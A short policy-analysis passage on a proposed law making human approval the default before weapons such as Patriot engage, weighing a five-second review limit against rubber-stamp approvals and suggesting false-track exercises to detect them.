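ARI's better argument, set out in its longer policy paper, is that the law would make human approval the norm, so a service that wanted a weapon to fire without it would have to justify an exemption or a waiver. Under such a law, the Army would have had to justify making automatic engagement Patriot's default, at least against aircraft. ARI also accepts that time alone is not enough and that operators need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

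A time limit is easier to enforce than any of those because an inspector can check the five seconds in a log. But an operator who waits five seconds and then approves everything would also meet it. To detect this, Congress could also require exercises with false tracks and ask each service to report how many engagements of false tracks its crews vetoed and how many real threats they let through.
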